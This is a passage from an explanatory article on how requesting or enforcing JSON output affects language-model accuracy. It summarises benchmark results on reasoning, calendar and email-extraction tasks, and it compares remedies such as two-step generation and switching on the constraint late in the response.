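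In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All 200 entries were valid in both conditions, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% when JSON was requested to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. For a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model produced a valid entry with the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

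With the schema enforced, 102 of the 104 wrong entries had only the duration wrong. This looks more like a fault in how this model and engine handled one number than a general loss of ability. The result is also hard to reconcile with the formula for constrained decoding. If the model already wrote valid entries every time, Z should have been close to 1 and the constraint should have changed very little. The engine may have imposed a field order or spacing that the model would not have chosen, or the two set-ups may have differed in another way. Ray did not isolate the cause.

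The problems were synthetic and the models very small, so the sizes of these losses don't apply to stronger models. But the calendar test shows why a developer should compare the content of answers with and without a constraint, even when validity is 100% in both cases.

### Spare capacity, or just room to write

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, proposes instead that a required format hurts performance only when the task already takes most of a model's ability. Fan did not test enforcing a schema token by token, so this evidence mainly concerns asking for a format.

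The comparison used 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and three main prompts. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second asked for a long JSON object with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The third asked for the same analysis in prose, which controls for the extra instructions.

| Accuracy | Step by step | Detailed prose | Long JSON |
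|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's drop had a simpler cause, which was the token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON answers were incomplete. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its score with step-by-step reasoning. Fan counts running out of tokens as a form of limited capacity, but a developer can fix it by raising the limit.

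GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for the theory, because none of its answers reached the limit and raising the limit hardly helped. But its loss depended on the schema. In a separate run, it scored 59.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 58.3% with a short schema that had one reasoning field, and 36.3% with the long schema.

The evidence that JSON doesn't affect Sonnet's accuracy is weaker than it appears from the table. When Fan later repeated the long-JSON test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, but nobody outside the company can check that. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost equally without JSON, so a model's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how much spare capacity it has.

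Fan also reports weak evidence that strong closed models may lose some accuracy. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% with free text to 91.0% with JSON. The model solved ten problems only with free text and three only with JSON, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Enforced JSON in data extraction

Most of these tests involve reasoning, whereas many programs only need a model to copy details from a text into fields. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 synthetic emails, such as requests for sick leave or IT support. One set-up put the schema and an example in the prompt. Another used the same kind of prompt and also enforced the schema. These are the totals over all models:

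| | Schema in prompt | Schema in prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Complete failures | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcing the schema removed almost all the complete failures but produced slightly fewer fully correct records. The number of wrong values also rose, but this rise overstates the harm. A record that fails completely has no values to count, so its wrong fields are counted only once the constraint makes it valid.

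But some records got worse with the constraint. DeepSeek-R1-14B returned 433 perfect records without it and 364 with it. For the DeepSeek models, the engine may have blocked the reasoning trace. That can't explain the result for GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. Its number of records with errors rose from 473 to 555.

Tenckhoff and colleagues found that the schema still had to be described in the prompt even when it was enforced during generation. When they enforced it without describing it, only 6,129 records were fully correct.

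The constraint helped models that often failed without it. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B had errors in 790 records with the prompt alone and 605 with the schema enforced. A developer whose model already returns valid records almost every time has less to gain, and could compare the number of fully correct records with and without the schema before deciding whether to enforce it.

### Reasoning first and formatting second

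If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate them. In two-step generation, the model first answers in free text, from a prompt that doesn't mention the format. A second request then asks a model to put that answer into the schema, usually with constrained decoding. In the clinic example, the first step would produce a paragraph about chest tightness that ends with "high", and the second would produce the JSON object.

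Lee and colleagues compared two-step generation with asking for everything at once. Two-step generation significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly lowered it in two. In mathematics, the six open-weight models scored 5 to 10 points below their free-text results in one step, but between 1 point below and 3 points above them in two steps. Switching on thinking gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points without a second request, but lowered accuracy in 11 of the 72 combinations.

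Two-step generation roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a second wait. There are cheaper ways to let the model reason first. Fan asked for free reasoning and then JSON within one response, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Nguyen and colleagues let the model write freely until it was about to end its response, and only then switched on the constraint for a short JSON object. This added fewer than 15 tokens. They compared it with two-step generation and with a reasoning field inside the JSON, enforcing the format and the type of answer each time:

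| Accuracy | Reasoning field in JSON | Constraint switched on late | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GSM8K* | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| *Last letters of four names* | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The late constraint did about as well as two steps, with much less overhead. A reasoning field was usually worse, sometimes far worse, but it was the best option for Qwen3-8B on the letters task. Differences of a few points here are no larger than the variation between prompt wordings.

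#### When the second step makes things worse

Formatting can damage a correct answer. Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to write its solutions to logic puzzles in LaTeX, giving it a formal grammar but no examples. Its accuracy was 63.1% in free text, 31.8% when it solved and formatted the puzzles in one step, and 26.8% when it solved them first and formatted the answers in a second step. When the formatting prompt also included examples, two-step accuracy rose to 66.4%. The model had evidently solved many of the puzzles but needed examples to write the answers in LaTeX.

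Thinking did not prevent this kind of loss. With thinking on and both the grammar and examples in the prompt, Olmo 3.1 32B scored 91.9% on mathematics in free text. Its score was 7.1 points lower when it answered in LaTeX in one step, and 17.9 points lower when the answers were put into LaTeX in a second step. With JSON, the two-step score was as good as the free-text score.

Some two-step scores were well above the free-text scores, which reformatting alone can't explain. The second request may let the model reconsider its answer, or make it commit to one that the first response left unclear. Such a step can also make an answer worse, so it is risky to assume that it only copies.

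The clinic could check that the model copied the urgency correctly by having the first step end with a line that contains only the urgency. A program could then compare this line with the "urgency" field in the final object and send the message to a nurse if they differ. The program could also fill in that field from the line, so the model would only have to write the reason.
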